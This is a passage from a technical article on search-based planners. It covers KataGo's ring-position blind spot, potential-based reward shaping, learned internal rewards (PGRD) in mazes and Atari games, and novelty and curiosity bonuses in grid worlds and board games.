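Since then KataGo has become stronger, but its developers have mostly worked on ordinary play. According to KataGo's *Bunch of bugfixes yay, and better Metal for MacOS* (2026) and earlier release notes, in April 2025 the program began recording the estimated win rate and score after each searched move, as a possible new training target. An optional feature added in October 2025 is more relevant to the problem. If a user explores a line and KataGo finds a good move it had missed, it stores the result and can use it when the user goes back to an earlier position. The feature spreads a correction only after the search has found it, so a person or another process still has to guide the search to that move.

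KataGo's training site added stronger networks in March and April 2026. By then, volunteers had contributed more than 93 million training games. In August, the Go analysis service AI Sensei switched to KataGo's new transformer networks and reported fewer misreadings of complicated fights. Its announcement includes no results against ring attacks, and Tseng and colleagues' experiment is a reason not to assume that a transformer fixes this weakness.

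### How much rarity excuses

Wu estimates that large rings whose safety is in doubt occur naturally in fewer than one game in a thousand. If so, the error hardly affects KataGo's results in ordinary games, which are still extremely good. In July 2026, the world's top-ranked player, Shin Jin-seo, beat KataGo by two games to one, but only with a two-stone handicap. 信報財經新聞's *AI大戰丨圍棋世一逆轉擊敗AI KataGo 奪逾百萬獎金* (2026) reports that Shin began the deciding game with an estimated 99% chance of winning and had five hours to think, while KataGo had to move within 20 seconds.

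The rarity of ring positions also explains why self-play didn't correct the error. Misjudging a kind of position that almost never comes up in training adds very little to the network's loss. Starting a few tenths of a percent of self-play games from ring positions was enough to change many of KataGo's evaluations.

But the error's frequency in normal play is a poor guide to how often it matters against an opponent trying to exploit it. A Go expert on Wang and colleagues' team learned the ring attack from the attacker's games and, without computer help, won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot online. The expert even won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, an advantage that would practically guarantee a human professional the win.

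Rarity also does not show that rings are the only large error. Researchers found the gift attack only after KataGo had been training against rings for a year. Even on the small 9-by-9 board, where KataGo's opening books draw on very large searches, *KataGo 9x9 Opening Books update* (2026) reports that most lines judged to be draws stayed the same between the 2024 and 2026 versions, but some evaluations changed greatly.

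A planner can also make a rare error common on its own, because it favors actions with high estimated values, including those that lead to overrated positions. KataGo enters ring positions partly because its network rates them as wins. The same selection effect can arise when a search uses a trained model to score reasoning steps on unfamiliar problems.

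## Reward functions learned for limited planners in a maze and in Atari games

In Go, the objective reward is the result of the game, and the errors lie in the learned values of unfinished positions. A designer can also change the rewards that a planner adds up along the way, for example by adding a bonus for progress. A careless bonus can do more lasting damage than a wrong leaf value because further search does not reduce the bonus's effect.

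### A bonus that sent a bicycle in circles

In 1998, Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm described a program that was learning to ride a bicycle to a goal. They rewarded it for riding towards the goal but did not penalize it for riding away. The program rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point, because it earned rewards on the part of each circle that led towards the goal and received no penalty on the rest.

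Klassen's (2016) lecture slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, reduce the bicycle problem to four places in a row, with the goal beyond the last one. Each move between places has a reward of −1, and the final move to the goal has a reward of 100. To speed things up, the designer adds 3 to the reward for each forward move between places. A forward move then gives 2 and a backward move still gives −1, so each trip forwards and back gives a total of 1. Without discounting, the bicycle gets the most reward by moving back and forth forever and never reaching the goal.

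How much the bonus harms a planner depends on how far ahead the planner looks. Suppose the planner enumerates every path to a fixed depth and replans after each move. If it looks one or two steps ahead, the bonus leads it straight to the goal. If it looks three or more steps ahead, it turns back at the fourth place, because going back, then forward, then to the goal earns 101 instead of 100. It faces the same choice each time it returns to the fourth place, so it never reaches the goal. Deeper search causes the failure here, although it often corrects a bad leaf value.

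### Potential-based shaping

Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell published the standard remedy in 1999. The designer gives every state $s$ a potential $\Phi(s)$, a number that is higher for more promising states, and adds to the reward for each step

$$F(s, s') = \gamma \Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

In the bicycle example, suppose the four places have potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9, and the goal also has 9. Each forward move between places still earns a bonus of 3, but each backward move now loses 3. A trip forwards and back gives a total reward of −2, as it did before anyone added a bonus, and the planner rides straight to the goal at any search depth.

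To see why this works in general, add up the extra rewards along the first $H$ steps of any path:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{H-1} \gamma^t \left[\gamma \Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\right] = \gamma^H \Phi(s_H) - \Phi(s_0)$$

Each potential between the first and last states is added when the planner enters the state and subtracted, with the same discount, when it leaves, so the two terms cancel. On an infinite path, if $\gamma$ is below 1 and the potentials are bounded, $\gamma^H \Phi(s_H)$ shrinks to zero. This leaves only $-\Phi(s_0)$, which depends only on the starting state.

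Shaping therefore changes the return of every path from $s_0$, and the expected return of every policy, by the same amount. The best policy stays the best, and any worse policy falls short of it by as much as before. In undiscounted tasks that always end, the argument still works if all terminal states have the same potential. According to the course notes *Reward Shaping*, Porteus had established a similar result in 1975.

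The theorem holds for any potential, but some are more useful than others. If the potential of each state equals its true value $V^*$, the best action in every state has a shaped value of zero and every worse action has a negative one. Designers therefore try to approximate $V^*$. Klassen gives an example from the 1999 paper in which a program crosses a grid, receives a reward of −1 for each step, and succeeds in 80% of its moves. A reasonable potential is minus the distance to the goal divided by 0.8, so a square eight steps away has a potential of −10.

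### What changes when the planner stops early

A planner that stops after $H$ steps does not get rid of the term $\gamma^H \Phi(s_H)$. With shaping, the return it calculates for a path is

$$\sum_{t=0}^{H-1} \gamma^t R_O(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1}) + \gamma^H \Phi(s_H) - \Phi(s_0)$$

where $R_O$ is the objective reward. The first two terms are exactly what the planner would get from leaf evaluation with $\Phi$ as the heuristic value. The third is the same for every path from the present state, so it cannot affect the choice. Sorg and colleagues conclude that potential-based shaping and leaf evaluation are equivalent for any finite horizon. The equivalence also holds inside UCT's tree, because shaping shifts the average scores of all the actions at a node by the same amount.

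This limits what a designer can conclude from the 1999 theorem. The theorem guarantees that shaping doesn't change which policy is optimal over the whole future, but a planner with a short horizon may not follow that policy even without shaping. Suppose the misleading heuristic values from the earlier worked example, 0.7 for the worse action and 0.2 for the better one, serve as potentials. A planner that looks one step ahead would choose at random without shaping, but always chooses the worse action once shaping is added. The theorem still holds, because a planner that searched to the end would choose the better action either way.

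Wiewiora (2011) proved that when a program learns action values from experience, shaping has the same effect on its updates as changing its initial values. The program can gradually correct poor initial values, but a fixed-depth planner applies the same leaf values at every decision.

### Choosing a reward for a limited planner

If shaping can change a limited planner's behaviour anyway, a designer might drop the restriction to potentials and look for whichever reward gives the best results. Sorg and colleagues call this the optimal reward problem:

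$$R^* = \arg\max_R \; \mathbb{E}\left[\,U_{R_O}(h) \mid G(R), M\,\right]$$

Here $G(R)$ is a particular planner that searches with the internal reward $R$, $M$ is its environment, and $h$ is the history of what actually happens. $U_{R_O}(h)$ is the objective return of $h$. Since $R_O$ is one of the candidates for $R$, the planner can't do worse with the best internal reward than with $R_O$. The best internal reward may be misspecified on purpose, to offset another error in the planner.

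*Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness* (Sorg, Singh and Lewis, 2010) tested the idea with a simulated bird that looks for worms in a 3-by-3 grid. The three rows are dead-end corridors, and a worm lies at the end of one of them. When the bird eats it, another appears in one of the other two corridors. The objective reward is 1 per worm, and the planner must search up to eight steps ahead to find the next worm. With a shorter horizon, it often finds no reward and moves at random.

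They added an internal reward for actions the bird had not taken recently in its current state, and chose the best weights separately for each search depth. This sometimes did as well as searching two steps deeper with the objective reward alone. The benefit was greatest at intermediate depths and disappeared at depth zero, where the bird did not plan, and at depth eight, where it could already act optimally.

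In three other tests, the planner had no depth limit, but its information about the world was incomplete or wrong. In the first, the bird saw a worm only when it was on the same square. In the second, it could not tell apart two squares in a dark room. In the third, a fan blew the bird away from the worm, but the planner's model assumed that the worm's position did not affect the bird's movement. The table shows worms eaten per step.

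| World | Random actions | Objective reward | Best internal reward | Reference planner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden worm | 0.0060 | 0.0000086 | 0.0745 | 0.1153 |
| Dark room | 0.0044 | 0.0138 | 0.0895 | 0.0903 |
| Fan | 0.0018 | 0.0335 | 0.0806 | 0.0826 |

In the world with the hidden worm, the reference planner keeps track of the corridors it has already checked. In the other two worlds, it takes the best route around the squares that the model gets wrong.

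When the worm was hidden, the bird whose planner pursued the objective reward ate fewer than two worms in 200,000 steps, while random actions would yield about 1,200. The bird probably kept returning to where it had last found a worm, although none could reappear there until it had eaten one elsewhere. Rewarding the bird for going to places it had not recently visited broke this habit.

In the dark room and fan worlds, the best internal reward included a penalty for places where the model's predictions had been poor. Sorg and colleagues rounded the weights and used the same reward in both worlds, which yielded 0.0896 and 0.0801 worms per step. At least in these small examples, then, a reward could carry over to another world where the planner had a similar weakness.

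### UCT's errors

UCT has a finite-horizon bias because it stops each simulation early. It also has two errors that a longer horizon does not remove. Sampling variance comes from estimating values with a limited number of samples, and search control bias arises because poor early simulations affect the averages.

Correct leaf values fix only the finite-horizon bias. A planner that enumerates every path has no other error, so no internal reward can help it more than correct leaf values do. Sampling variance and search control bias arise throughout the tree. Step rewards can reduce these errors more than leaf values can, because step rewards can depend on the whole path.

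Sorg and colleagues illustrate the difference with two equally long paths between the same two states, neither of which earns any objective reward. Any leaf value or potential gives both paths the same return, but an ordinary step reward can favour one of them. If one path runs beside a pit, for example, a small penalty there can steer early simulations away from it.

### How PGRD learns a reward

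*Reward Design via Online Gradient Ascent* (Sorg, Singh and Lewis) introduced policy gradient for reward design (PGRD), which improves the internal reward while the planner acts. The reward has adjustable parameters $\theta$, such as a table with one number for each possible transition. PGRD repeats four steps.

1. The planner searches with the internal reward and calculates a score $Q(s,a)$ for each action.
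2. It chooses an action at random, with a probability $\mu(a|s)$ proportional to $e^{\tau Q(s,a)}$. A large $\tau$ makes it choose the highest-scoring action most of the time.
3. It takes the action in the real environment and receives the objective reward.
4. It changes $\theta$ to make the actions that preceded objective reward more likely.

The search maximises the internal reward, but only the objective reward determines how the parameters change. Larger bonuses therefore improve a planner's results only if they lead to actions that earn more objective reward.

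The fourth step requires knowing how a change in the parameters would affect the planner's choice:

$$\nabla_\theta \ln \mu(a|s) = \tau \left[ \nabla_\theta Q(s,a) - \sum_b \mu(b|s)\, \nabla_\theta Q(s,b) \right]$$

In the version for UCT, $\nabla_\theta Q(s,a)$ is an average over the simulations that began with action $a$. If the reward is a table, this average measures how often those simulations used each transition, with later uses discounted.

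Suppose a planner at a junction is equally likely to go left or right. Every simulation that starts left crosses a certain bridge on its second step, and none that start right do. If the planner goes left and soon receives an objective reward, PGRD increases the bonus for crossing the bridge, even if the bridge itself gives no objective reward. PGRD decreases the bonus if the planner goes right and soon receives an objective reward.

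Rewards often arrive late, so PGRD keeps a fading record $z$ of these gradients:

$$z \leftarrow \beta z + \nabla_\theta \ln \mu(a|s), \qquad \theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha\, r_O\, z$$

Here $r_O$ is the objective reward just received, $\alpha$ sets the size of each change, and $\beta$, which is below 1, determines how long an action keeps getting credit.

Sorg and colleagues proved that PGRD converges for planners that enumerate every path to a fixed depth, usually to a local optimum of the objective return. At that point, small changes to the reward no longer help, although a very different reward might be better. The version for UCT has no such proof, and it ignores how changing the reward also changes which branches UCT explores. This effect disappears as the number of simulations grows, so the approximation is least accurate with few simulations, when a learned reward would be most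 useful.

### Learned rewards in the Marble Maze

Sorg and colleagues compared learned rewards with leaf values in random 5-by-5 mazes with 8 pits and the start and goal in opposite corners. Reaching the goal earned a reward of 1 and sent the planner back to the start. Falling into a pit also sent it back, but earned nothing. Moves always succeeded, so the environment added no noise. UCT ran 100 simulations per decision.

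PGRD learned either a general reward, with a separate number for every transition, or a potential, which is equivalent to learning leaf values. The experiments also included exact leaf values, computed by solving each maze in advance.

The learned general rewards led to nearly optimal behaviour at every search depth from 1 to 15. They beat leaf evaluation at depths 5 and 15, even when the leaf values were exact. A planner that used only the objective reward did better at depth 15 than at depth 5, but leaf values helped less at depth 15. At depth 5, the leaf values that PGRD learned beat the exact ones.

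The extra depth probably hurt because the tree became too large to search well. With four moves per square, there are 1,024 sequences of five moves and about 1.07 billion sequences of fifteen. A hundred simulations can cover at most a tenth of the shorter sequences and almost none of the longer ones. Most long simulations therefore include many poorly chosen moves, so even an exact leaf value is for a position that a sensible planner would never have reached.

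Sorg and colleagues found the same pattern with Sparse Sampling, a planner that tries every action but samples only a few of each action's possible outcomes (two in this test). Moves went sideways 20% of the time. With exact leaf values, the planner performed better at depth 1 than at depth 3, while learned rewards brought its performance close to optimal at every depth tested.

A planner that looked only one step ahead with accurate leaf values would act perfectly, so these results are not a reason to avoid them. The reward tables were also large enough to store a complete solution to the small maze. Sorg and colleagues had proved in their PGRD paper that a table with a number for every state and action can produce any policy, even if the planner's model is wrong.

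In an earlier test of this, the planner used a map of the worm corridors that left out the walls. It still learned to behave optimally, but took more than ten times as long as with a correct model. Deeper search slowed learning further. The fastest learner did not search at all, so in a small world a learned reward can replace much of the planning.

### When learning the reward is worth the time

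*Strong Mitigation* (Bratman, Singh and colleagues, 2012) compared planners with equal processor time per decision, including the time spent learning a reward, because a planner could have used that time to search instead.

In a 5-by-3 version of the worm world, a planner that enumerated every path did better with a learned reward if it had less than about 0.22 milliseconds per decision. With more time, it did better by searching deeper with the objective reward, which gave optimal behavior at depth 11. In a larger world with pits, the threshold for UCT with a correct model was about 8 milliseconds. When UCT also had to learn its model, learning a reward was better at every budget tested, partly because the reward encouraged exploration that improved the model.

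Bratman and colleagues also tested learned rewards in the board game Othello, on 6-by-6 and 8-by-8 boards. The learned reward was a weighted count of the pieces, with a separate weight for each square. At the largest search setting, learning nearly doubled the time per decision. Even so, a smaller search with a learned reward played better than a larger search that took the same time and used only wins, draws and losses as its reward. The planners trained for 30,000 games against one fixed opponent, so some of what they learned may have been specific to that opponent.

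*Optimal Rewards for Cooperative Agents* (Liu, Singh and colleagues, 2014) applied the method to pairs of UCT planners that shared an objective but couldn't communicate. Each planner learned its own internal reward. These pairs did better than pairs in which both planners searched with the shared objective, even after accounting for the learning time. Separate rewards also helped the two planners take on different roles.

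### Bonuses from a neural network in Atari games

A video game has too many possible screens to store a reward for each one in a table. In *Deep Learning for Reward Design to Improve Monte Carlo Tree Search*, Guo, Singh and colleagues (2016) introduced PGRD-DL, which uses a convolutional neural network instead of a table. The network receives the last four screens and outputs a bonus for each action. The internal reward is this bonus plus the objective reward. UCT uses the game's emulator to simulate future play.

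The original PGRD updates varied so much that the network's training could break down. Guo and colleagues reduced the variation by subtracting the recent average reward from each new reward, so that only results better or worse than usual changed the parameters.

UCT ran 100 simulations per decision, each reaching 100 frames ahead, or less than two seconds of play. It chose a new action every fourth frame, so each simulation covered 25 decisions. The fading record in PGRD-DL lasted longer. With $\beta$ at 0.99, an action still received more than a third of its original credit for a reward 100 decisions later. The bonus could therefore reflect consequences beyond the reach of the search.

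In Q\*Bert, for instance, the character can jump off a pyramid, and the player loses a life only after the character has fallen for many steps. The score does not change during the fall, but the network had learned to give the jump a negative bonus. In Ms. Pac-Man, it gave negative bonuses to moves that continued towards an enemy and positive ones to moves that led away.

Training lasted up to 5,000 games or a million steps. Guo and colleagues then froze the network and played 20 games with each planner. The learned bonus significantly improved the average score in 18 of 25 Atari games, by a factor of more than ten in four of them.

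The network also increased the time per decision from 200 milliseconds to 300. Guo and colleagues therefore ran UCT without the bonus but doubled either the length of each simulation, to 200 frames, or the number of simulations, to 200. Both versions took slightly longer per decision than UCT with the bonus. UCT with the learned bonus beat both in 15 of the 18 games. The table shows the average scores in some of the games.

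| Game | UCT with game score | UCT with learned bonus | Better of deeper and wider search |
|---|---|---|---|
| StarGunner | 21,050 | 826,785 | 33,000 |
| Demon Attack | 5,696 | 121,472 | 72,968 |
| Q\*Bert | 2,706 | 47,599 | 6,444 |
| Breakout | 48 | 746 | 516 |
| Asterix | 11,700 | 60,353 | 99,728 |
| Space Invaders | 1,488 | 1,824 | 2,154 |
| Up'n Down | 127,515 | 103,351 | 144,410 |

The first four rows contain all the gains of more than tenfold. In Breakout and Demon Attack, a deeper search achieved most of the improvement without learning. The learned bonus had its largest advantages over a larger search in StarGunner, with 25 times the score, and in Q\*Bert, with about seven times. In six of the 25 games, it more than doubled the score of the better large search.

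The equal times per decision also exclude training time. If each of a million training steps needed a full search of 300 milliseconds, the searches alone would take about three and a half days per game. That may be worthwhile for a planner that will play the game thousands of times, but probably not for one that will play it only a few times.

These scores are mainly of historical interest, because MuZero and other later programs learn a policy and value function to guide their search. The experiment is still useful because only the planner's reward changed, so the bonus accounts for the difference in scores.

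### Where the learned bonus did not help

The seven games without a significant improvement were Assault, Bank Heist, Beam Rider, Berzerk, Centipede, Up'n Down and Video Pinball. In most of them the average score changed by 10% or less. Up'n Down had the largest drop, 19%, or about two standard errors. In all seven, the better of the two larger searches scored higher on average than the learned bonus, though often by less than the uncertainty in the scores.

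One possible explanation is that UCT's limited search was not the main problem in these games. Doubling the search raised the average score by at most 26% in any of them, so a bonus may have had little to compensate for. However, a better reward can help a lot even when more search helps only modestly. In Alien, doubling the search raised the score by only 29%, while the bonus raised it more than fivefold.

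Another possible cause is the objective reward that Guo and colleagues used for training. They clipped it, replacing every increase in the score with +1 and every decrease with −1, so an event worth 1,000 points counted no more than one worth 10. PGRD-DL therefore learned to produce more scoring events, but the final comparison counted points. UCT without the bonus used the same clipped reward, so the comparison was fair in that respect. However, the clipped reward can be misspecified, and PGRD-DL cannot correct this because that reward is its training objective.

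Guo and colleagues also trained and tested each bonus at the same search depth and number of simulations, so the results do not show whether the bonus would help a planner with a different budget. The learned bonuses are not restricted to differences in potential, so they need not cancel along a path. If an action earns a bonus of 0.1 at every decision and the discount is 0.99 per decision, the bonuses add up to about 2.2 over 25 decisions and 4.0 over 50. A scoring event is worth at most 1 at either depth. Doubling the search depth could therefore nearly double the bonus's influence relative to a single scoring event, and a bonus that helped a shallow search might mislead a deeper one, as in the bicycle example.

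Retraining the bonus would be a safer way to use a larger budget. In the foraging and maze experiments, Sorg and colleagues chose or learned a separate reward for each search depth.

### Learned rewards after 2016

Much of the later work concerns programs that learn a policy instead of searching a tree. *On Learning Intrinsic Rewards For Policy Gradient Methods* (Zheng, Oh and Singh, 2018) adapted the optimal reward problem to such programs as a problem with two levels. At the inner level, the program improves its policy using the current internal reward. At the outer level, another process changes that reward so that the resulting policy earns more of the objective reward.

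Early methods for learning an intrinsic reward, like PGRD, needed the gradient of the policy, which ruled out many learning methods. *Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2025) derives a simpler update that does not need this gradient, so it can learn an intrinsic reward for any reinforcement learning program.

The outer level also takes a lot of computation, because it requires calculating how the best policy would change if the reward changed. This normally involves second derivatives, which are slow to compute for large neural networks. *Hypergradient-based Bilevel Reinforcement Learning with Improved Sample Complexity* (2026) avoids them by adding a reward for randomness at the inner level, which gives the best policy a known formula.

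By 2026, researchers had also begun to use language models to design rewards. Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, surveys systems in which a language model writes the reward function as code and revises it based on training results. In other systems, a vision-language model compares examples of behaviour, and the results of these comparisons update a potential function.

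Bahrpeyma separates methods that add something to the objective reward from those that replace it. The standard shaping guarantee applies directly only to additions, and its original form requires a fixed potential. In 2012, Devlin and Kudenko extended it to potentials that change during training. The sum still telescopes if each step subtracts exactly the number that the previous step added. A program that reuses stored experiences may mix potentials from different times, and then the terms need not cancel. Bahrpeyma found little theory on how changing rewards interact with stored experiences or with neural networks that are still learning their value estimates.

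## Novelty and curiosity bonuses in grid worlds and games

If the only objective reward lies at a distant goal, PGRD learns nothing until the planner reaches it by chance. More search doesn't help much, because every simulation that stops short of the goal returns zero. In Deep Sea, a common test problem, a program starts in the top left corner of a square grid and moves down one row per step, going left or right. The only large reward is in the bottom right corner. On a grid with 50 rows, random moves reach it about once in $10^{15}$ attempts.

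Designers therefore add an intrinsic reward for reaching new or surprising states, so that the planner has a reason to leave familiar ones.

### Three bonuses and the noisy TV

The simplest bonus is $1/\sqrt{N(s)}$, where $N(s)$ is the number of times the program has visited state $s$. The bonus is 1 on the first visit, 0.5 on the fourth and 0.1 on the hundredth.

To compute a curiosity bonus, the program trains a model to predict the next observation and uses the size of the model's error as the bonus. The bonus shrinks in familiar places because they become predictable.

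Random network distillation (RND) uses two neural networks. One has fixed random weights and turns each observation $x$ into a list of numbers $g(x)$. The other, $\hat g$, learns to reproduce those numbers for observations the program has already made. The bonus is the second network's error, $\|\hat g(x) - g(x)\|^2$, which tends to be large for unfamiliar observations.

All three bonuses can reward things that have nothing to do with the task. In 2018, Burda and colleagues put a screen showing random images in a simulated maze. *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues, 2024) recounts how a program with a prediction-error bonus can become "addicted" to watching such a screen. If the brightness of the next image is random with variance $\sigma^2$, even the best possible prediction has an expected squared error of $\sigma^2$, so the expected bonus never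 falls below that level. A visit-count bonus also fails if every image creates a new state. RND is less vulnerable because $g(x)$ depends only on the image already on the screen, but programs trained with it can start taking risks once they have used up the easy bonuses.

Lidayan, Dennis and Russell (2024) note in *BAMDP Shaping* that rewarding predictability instead of novelty can leave a program sitting in front of a blank wall.

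### When the corridor beats the goal

Suppose a planner must choose between two one-way doors. Behind one door, a goal worth 1 is ten steps away. Behind the other is a corridor full of noisy screens, which pays a bonus of 0.1 per step and never leads to the goal. With a discount of 0.95, the goal is worth $0.95^9 = 0.63$. If the designer multiplies the bonus by a weight $w$, the corridor's return over $H$ steps is

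$$0.1\,w\,\frac{1-0.95^H}{1-0.95} = 2w\,(1-0.95^H)$$

The table shows when the planner prefers the corridor. The last column keeps $w$ at 1 and assumes that the bonus shrinks by a fixed percentage per step and that the planner takes this shrinkage into account.

| Horizon in steps | Corridor's return at $w = 1$ | Corridor wins if $w$ is above | Corridor wins if the bonus shrinks per step by less than |
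|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.45 | 0 | any rate |
| 10 | 0.80 | 0.79 | 6.1% |
| 20 | 1.28 | 0.49 | 10.8% |
| 50 | 1.85 | 0.34 | 11.4% |
| No limit | 2.00 | 0.32 | 11.4% |

With a horizon of 5, the planner's search doesn't reach the goal, so any bonus is enough to mislead it. A horizon of exactly 10 is safest, because searching further only adds more bonuses to the corridor's total.

The outcome is worse without the doors. Suppose the screen is at the starting point, so the planner can watch it for a while and then set off. Waiting one step reduces the goal's value by 5%, or 0.0315. If the bonus is larger than this, a planner that looks at least 11 steps ahead waits, replans, and waits again. A weight of 0.32 is enough to keep it there forever, even though every plan it makes includes leaving.

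A fading bonus only delays the planner. If the screen gives a bonus of $0.1/\sqrt{n}$ on the $n$th step, the planner leaves after ten steps, when the next bonus would be below 0.0315. This delay reduces the goal's value, measured from the start, from 0.63 to 0.38.

### Novelty scores in board games

A planner can also use novelty to decide where to search without counting it as reward. Baier and Kaisers, in *Novelty in Monte Carlo Tree Search*, store two averages for each action, the usual value $Q(s,a)$ and a novelty score $\nu(s,a)$ for the states below it. The search follows the action with the highest

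$$b\,\nu(s,a) + (1-b)\,Q(s,a) + c\sqrt{\frac{\ln N(s)}{N(s,a)}}, \qquad b = \sqrt{\frac{\beta}{3N(s,a)+\beta}}$$

With $\beta = 1$, novelty has a weight of 0.5 after one visit and 0.06 after a hundred. When the search ends, the planner plays the move with the highest $Q$, regardless of novelty. The novelty score can therefore waste simulations, but it can't make a bad move look good the way a bonus inside $Q$ can.

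Almost every position deep in a board game is new, so plain counts are of little use. One of their measures estimates a "pseudocount" from simple facts, such as "white piece on d4". A model gives each position a probability $\rho$ by multiplying the frequencies of its facts, and $\rho'$ is the probability after the search has seen the position once more. The pseudocount is

$$\frac{\rho\,(1-\rho')}{\rho'-\rho}$$

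For a position with a single fact that the search has seen $C$ times, this equals $C$. Another measure, evaluation novelty, treats a position as new if it scores higher than every earlier position that shares some fact with it.

The table shows how often MCTS with novelty beat ordinary MCTS at the larger of two search budgets. Each range covers the results for the different novelty measures.

| Game | Hand-written evaluation, 5,000 simulations | Neural network, 2,500 simulations |
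|---|---|---|
| Connect 4 | 53.7–55.7% | 54.3–58.1% |
| Othello | 56.2–58.0% | 60.2–75.4% |
| Breakthrough | 59.3–60.9% | 50.7–54.2% |
| Knightthrough | 72.4–79.9% | 50.0% |
| Gomoku | 47.9–49.1% | 54.8–58.0% |
| AtariGo | not tested | 51.9–53.8% |

With hand-written evaluations, novelty significantly improved results in 6 of 20 comparisons at 1,000 simulations and in 16 of 20 at 5,000. Baier and Kaisers suspect that these evaluations make systematic errors, which more simulations don't correct unless something directs the search elsewhere. With neural networks, the benefit did not grow with the number of simulations.

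The results near 50% don't show that novelty is harmless, because Baier and Kaisers tuned each player over about 25,000 games. For Gomoku with a hand-written evaluation, the tuning set the size of the pseudocount score to zero. A designer who kept the Knightthrough settings instead might have lost games. Tuning also makes it hard to predict where novelty will help. *Novelty and MCTS* (Baier and Kaisers, 2021), an earlier version of the work, used the same evaluation novelty with hand-written evaluations and 5,000 simulations. It reported 65.3% in Connect 4 and 54.9% in Knightthrough, compared with 54.1% and 78.0% in the later version.

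Novelty also doesn't simply make up for a weak evaluation. In Gomoku, the benefit of novelty didn't correlate significantly with a network's strength across 22 networks from different stages of training. Guiding the search with random rollouts made it much weaker, and novelty then didn't help in any of the games in the 2021 experiments. Computing novelty takes time, but with one second per move the novelty players still won about 56% of games on average with either kind of evaluation.

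### Curiosity in MuZero-style search

In MiniGrid, a set of small grid worlds with rooms, keys and doors, a program usually earns no reward until it reaches the goal. In *LightZero*, Niu, Pu and colleagues (2023) tested ways to make a version of MuZero explore two of these maps, FourRooms and KeyCorridor. Standard MuZero did not explore enough, and doubling the number of simulations did not significantly improve it. A search through a MiniGrid map may compare many states that all look worthless, whereas a board game always ends in a result that the program can learn from.

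Choosing actions more randomly gave mixed results that varied widely between runs. With an RND bonus, the program needed the fewest steps in the environment to start collecting rewards. Niu and colleagues rescaled the bonus to between 0 and 1, then multiplied it by $1/300$. An episode lasts at most 300 steps, so its bonuses can't add up to more than 1, the largest possible reward for reaching the goal.

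This rule is sensible, but discounting weakens it. With the discount of 0.95 from the corridor example, collecting the maximum bonus on every step earns a discounted total of about 0.067, which is more than a goal is worth when it is 54 or more steps away. With a discount closer to 1, the goal has to be farther away before the bonuses outweigh it.

The bonus failed when Niu and colleagues computed it from MuZero's internal representation of a state instead of the original observation. They suggest that this representation kept changing during training, so familiar states continued to look new and the bonus was little better than noise.

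### Carrying uncertainty through the tree

UCT's exploration term depends on visit counts from the current search. It doesn't reflect whether a leaf's value is based on long experience or is a network's guess about a state the program has never visited. In *Epistemic Monte Carlo Tree Search*, Oren, Spaan and colleagues (2022) store, alongside the values, the uncertainty that more data would reduce.

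When a simulation adds a leaf, the planner estimates the variance of its predicted value. It also estimates the variance of each predicted reward on the path, using visit counts or RND. It then carries the total variance $u$ back up the tree:

$$u_k = \mathrm{Var}[\hat R(s_k, a_k)] + \gamma^2 u_{k+1}$$

The discount is squared because multiplying a quantity by $\gamma$ multiplies its variance by $\gamma^2$. For each action, the planner stores the average $\sigma(s,a)$ of the square roots of these variances. While gathering experience, it uses $Q + \beta\sigma$ in place of $Q$ in its selection rule. It sets $\beta$ to zero in evaluation games, which removes the curiosity bonus.

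Combining uncertainties by adding their variances also gives a smaller total than adding bonuses. If each step of the endless corridor has an uncertainty of 0.1, the combined uncertainty is $\sqrt{0.01/(1-0.95^2)} = 0.32$, while bonuses of the same size add up to 2. With $\beta = 1$, the planner would choose the goal, valued at 0.63. Adding variances is valid only if the errors on different steps are independent, which Oren and colleagues don't expect of neural networks in general. Adding the standard deviations instead is safe, but it brings the total back to 2.

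In Deep Sea, ordinary AlphaZero failed at every grid size, except in one run on the smallest grid, where the starting data happened to include the goal. Epistemic MCTS solved the problem with both AlphaZero and MuZero. A version of MuZero that used uncertainty estimates, but not in its search, solved the 40-row grid in two of five runs and the 50-row grid in none.

Another version of the problem contained something close to a noisy TV. Rewards averaged 1 at the goal and 0 in the opposite corner, both with a standard deviation of 1. AlphaZero with Epistemic MCTS learned to prefer the goal on a 50-row grid. Its uncertainty estimates depend on how much data it has, so they fall as it visits the noisy corner, even though the rewards there stay unpredictable.

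Oren and colleagues also had programs write code in Subleq, a language with a single instruction, and rewarded them only for a correct program. The harder task was to output the input unchanged. The known solution is six symbols long, and with 16 choices for each symbol, there are about 16.8 million possible sequences of that length. AlphaZero found a solution in far fewer attempts with Epistemic MCTS than without it. With Epistemic MCTS, it found one much sooner when it counted only the program's inputs and outputs and ignored code differences that didn't affect them.

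Trenkwalder, López Incera and colleagues (2022), in *Automated Gadget Discovery in Science*, tie novelty to the objective even more closely. Their MCTS program designs simulated quantum optics experiments and receives a bonus only when it finds a new successful design. Once a branch has produced a set number of these, its novelty count returns to zero, a rule they call boredom. The program would get no bonus for watching a noisy TV, but it would also get none for exploring before its first success. By contrast, RMaxTS, a search method for theorem proving, rewards new states whether or not they lead to a proof.

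### Bonuses that leave the best policy unchanged

The obvious way to limit a harmful bonus is to reduce its weight. Forbes and colleagues describe an automatic version by Chen, Hong, Pajarinen and Agrawal (2022), which raises the weight where exploration is useful and lowers it elsewhere. Chen and colleagues treat this as a constrained optimisation problem, in which the policy must maximise the two rewards together while earning as much extrinsic reward as the best policy for that reward alone. In the example with two doors, the corridor earns no extrinsic reward, so it fails this condition whatever the bonus's weight. The bonus can then affect only the choice between equally good routes to the goal. In practice, the program must estimate the best extrinsic return while it is still learning. Forbes and colleagues object that the method doesn't guarantee an unchanged optimal policy and needs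 extra networks and settings.

Potential-based shaping is guaranteed to leave the optimal policy unchanged, but its ordinary form doesn't cover novelty bonuses. A potential $\Phi(s)$ gives each state one fixed number, so the shaping reward for a move between two particular states is always the same. A visit-count bonus of $1/\sqrt{n}$ for that move is 1 the first time and 0.71 the second, and no choice of $\Phi(s)$ can produce both. Prediction-error bonuses also change for the same move, because they depend on the weights of a network that is still training.

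Forbes and colleagues solve this by making the program pay its bonuses back. In potential-based intrinsic motivation (PBIM), it repays everything at the end of the episode. Generalized reward matching (GRM) lets the designer choose when. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025) gives the adjusted bonus at step $t$ as

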